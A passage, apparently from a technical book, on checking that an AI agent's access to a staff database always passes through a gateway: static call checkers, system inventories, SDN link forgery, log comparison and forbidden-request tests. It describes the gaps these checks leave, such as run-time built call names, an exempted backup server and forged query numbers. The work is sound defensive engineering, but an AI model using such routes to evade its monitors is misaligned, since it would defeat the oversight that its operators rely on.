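SoundGate's code checker does a smaller version of this job. The developer registers the functions that have outside effects, such as the one that sends email, and the checker flags every place where the code calls one directly instead of through the wrapper.

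The checker misses calls whose target the program determines at run time. If the code joins "send_" and "email" and then calls whatever function has that name, the checker finds no call to send_email. It also doesn't search third-party libraries, so a reporting library that emails its own crash logs would pass. Nor does it warn about functions that nobody added to the register. Khan claims only that the checker makes an accidental bypass less likely. The kernel's network rules block outside connections from tools the checker misses, but a forgotten tool that runs once a year could go unnoticed until it runs.

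### Where the model and the system part ways

In each of these methods, a program searches a description of the system, and the description can be wrong. The most common error is an omission, such as the file server's link to the backup server. An operator can reduce omissions by taking the inventory from the system instead of from people's memories. The operator can get a list of every account that may log in to the database from the database itself, the switches' tables from the switches, and all the system calls from the kernel's code. A list made this way would include the reporting script's account even if its owner had left the company.

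Even a complete description of a network can differ from what is running. Kazemian and colleagues deliberately left out the hardware addresses that switches learn from traffic, because those entries can hide faults until they expire. VeriFlow's prototype can't handle rules that rewrite headers, such as those Panopticon's controlled switches use to replace one port's label with another's.

An attacker can even falsify the description of the network being checked. In *SPHINX*, Dhawan, Poddar and colleagues tested four popular controllers and found them vulnerable to attacks from inside the network. In one attack, an ordinary machine forges the messages that switches use to announce their links, so the controller adds a nonexistent link to its map. Even a thorough search of that map would not show whether the real network has an unmediated path.

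The check also has to be repeated after every change, even an edit to code unrelated to security. Jaeger and colleagues warned that ordinary changes to the Linux kernel could leave a hook in the wrong place, and wanted kernel developers to rerun the analysis as part of their normal work. Most of the analysis could be automated, but false alarms remained the main obstacle. Developers who have to dismiss dozens of false alarms after each change will eventually dismiss a real warning.

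### Comparing the resource's log with the gateway's

An operator can also start from the resource and ask whether everything that happened there came through the gateway. Salas's program did this by comparing the ledger with the outside system's journal. For the staff database, the gateway could add a number to each query it sends, so that the two logs match up without depending on synchronised clocks. One morning's entries might look like this:

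| Time | Gateway's log | Database's log |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Nothing | Salary table read, no number |
| 09:14 | Query 5117, average pay | Query 5117, average pay |
| 09:20 | Query 5118, average pay | Query 5118, all salaries |
| 09:31 | Query 5119, average pay | Nothing |

The 02:00 entry came from the reporting script. At 09:20, something changed the query after the gateway had approved it. Query 5119 may have failed, or the database's log may have a gap that could hide other reads. If a query number appears twice in the database's log, somebody has probably copied it to make a direct query look legitimate.

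The comparison works only if the database records reads as well as changes and someone actually does the comparison. Anthropic had the evidence of its open test environment for months before anyone searched for it.

Exceptions weaken the comparison further. If the agent gets salaries through a backup job, the database records a read by the backup server, which reads the data every night. The company has exempted that server, so the comparison flags nothing unless it also checks the time and the amount of data. The graph search finds this path before anyone uses it if the link is on the list. The comparison needs no list, but it can find a path only after somebody has used it.

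Dhawan and colleagues apply the same idea to switches. Their system, SPHINX, records each flow's path from the instructions the controller sends, then compares the traffic counts that the switches along the path report. A switch that diverts or drops packets, or misreports its counts, stands out from the others as long as most of them behave correctly. SPHINX detected all the attacks in their tests, in under a millisecond on average with 1,000 machines, and raised no false alarms on three recordings of harmless traffic. But they assumed that no traffic passes between controlled and traditional devices, so these results don't carry over to a hybrid network.

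### Sending requests that should fail

The most direct test is to attempt what the policy forbids. A test program on the agent's virtual machine tries to connect to the database, an outside website and a neighbouring machine. Every attempt should fail. The program should ask for a made-up employee's record, so that a successful attempt doesn't expose anyone's salary.

Failed attempts to reach the database directly prove little if the test itself is broken. If the database's address is mistyped, every connection fails and the test appears to pass. The program therefore also needs an attempt that should succeed, such as the same query through the gateway. Khan took a similar precaution when testing rules that confine a tool's file writes. Before each run, a short check forbade all writing and confirmed that a write failed, because the test would otherwise have falsely passed on a kernel that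 ignored the rules.

A tester can also break the protection on purpose to see whether the tests detect it. Khan put five deliberate faults into SoundGate's decision code, one at a time. The main test suite caught four, and only a check that ran competing threads in every possible order caught the fifth. For the staff database, an administrator could briefly open a direct route from a test machine and see whether the alarm goes off.

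Test traffic checks only the paths somebody thought to try. Trying every port on 50 resources from each of 200 machines takes about 655 million attempts, which is more than a week at 1,000 a second, and the network will have changed by then. An operator can instead run a small set of tests after every change, starting with paths that earlier searches found and that have since been closed. Each attempt that reaches the database should also appear in its log as a refused login. If one is missing, the log comparison can't detect connections on that path either.
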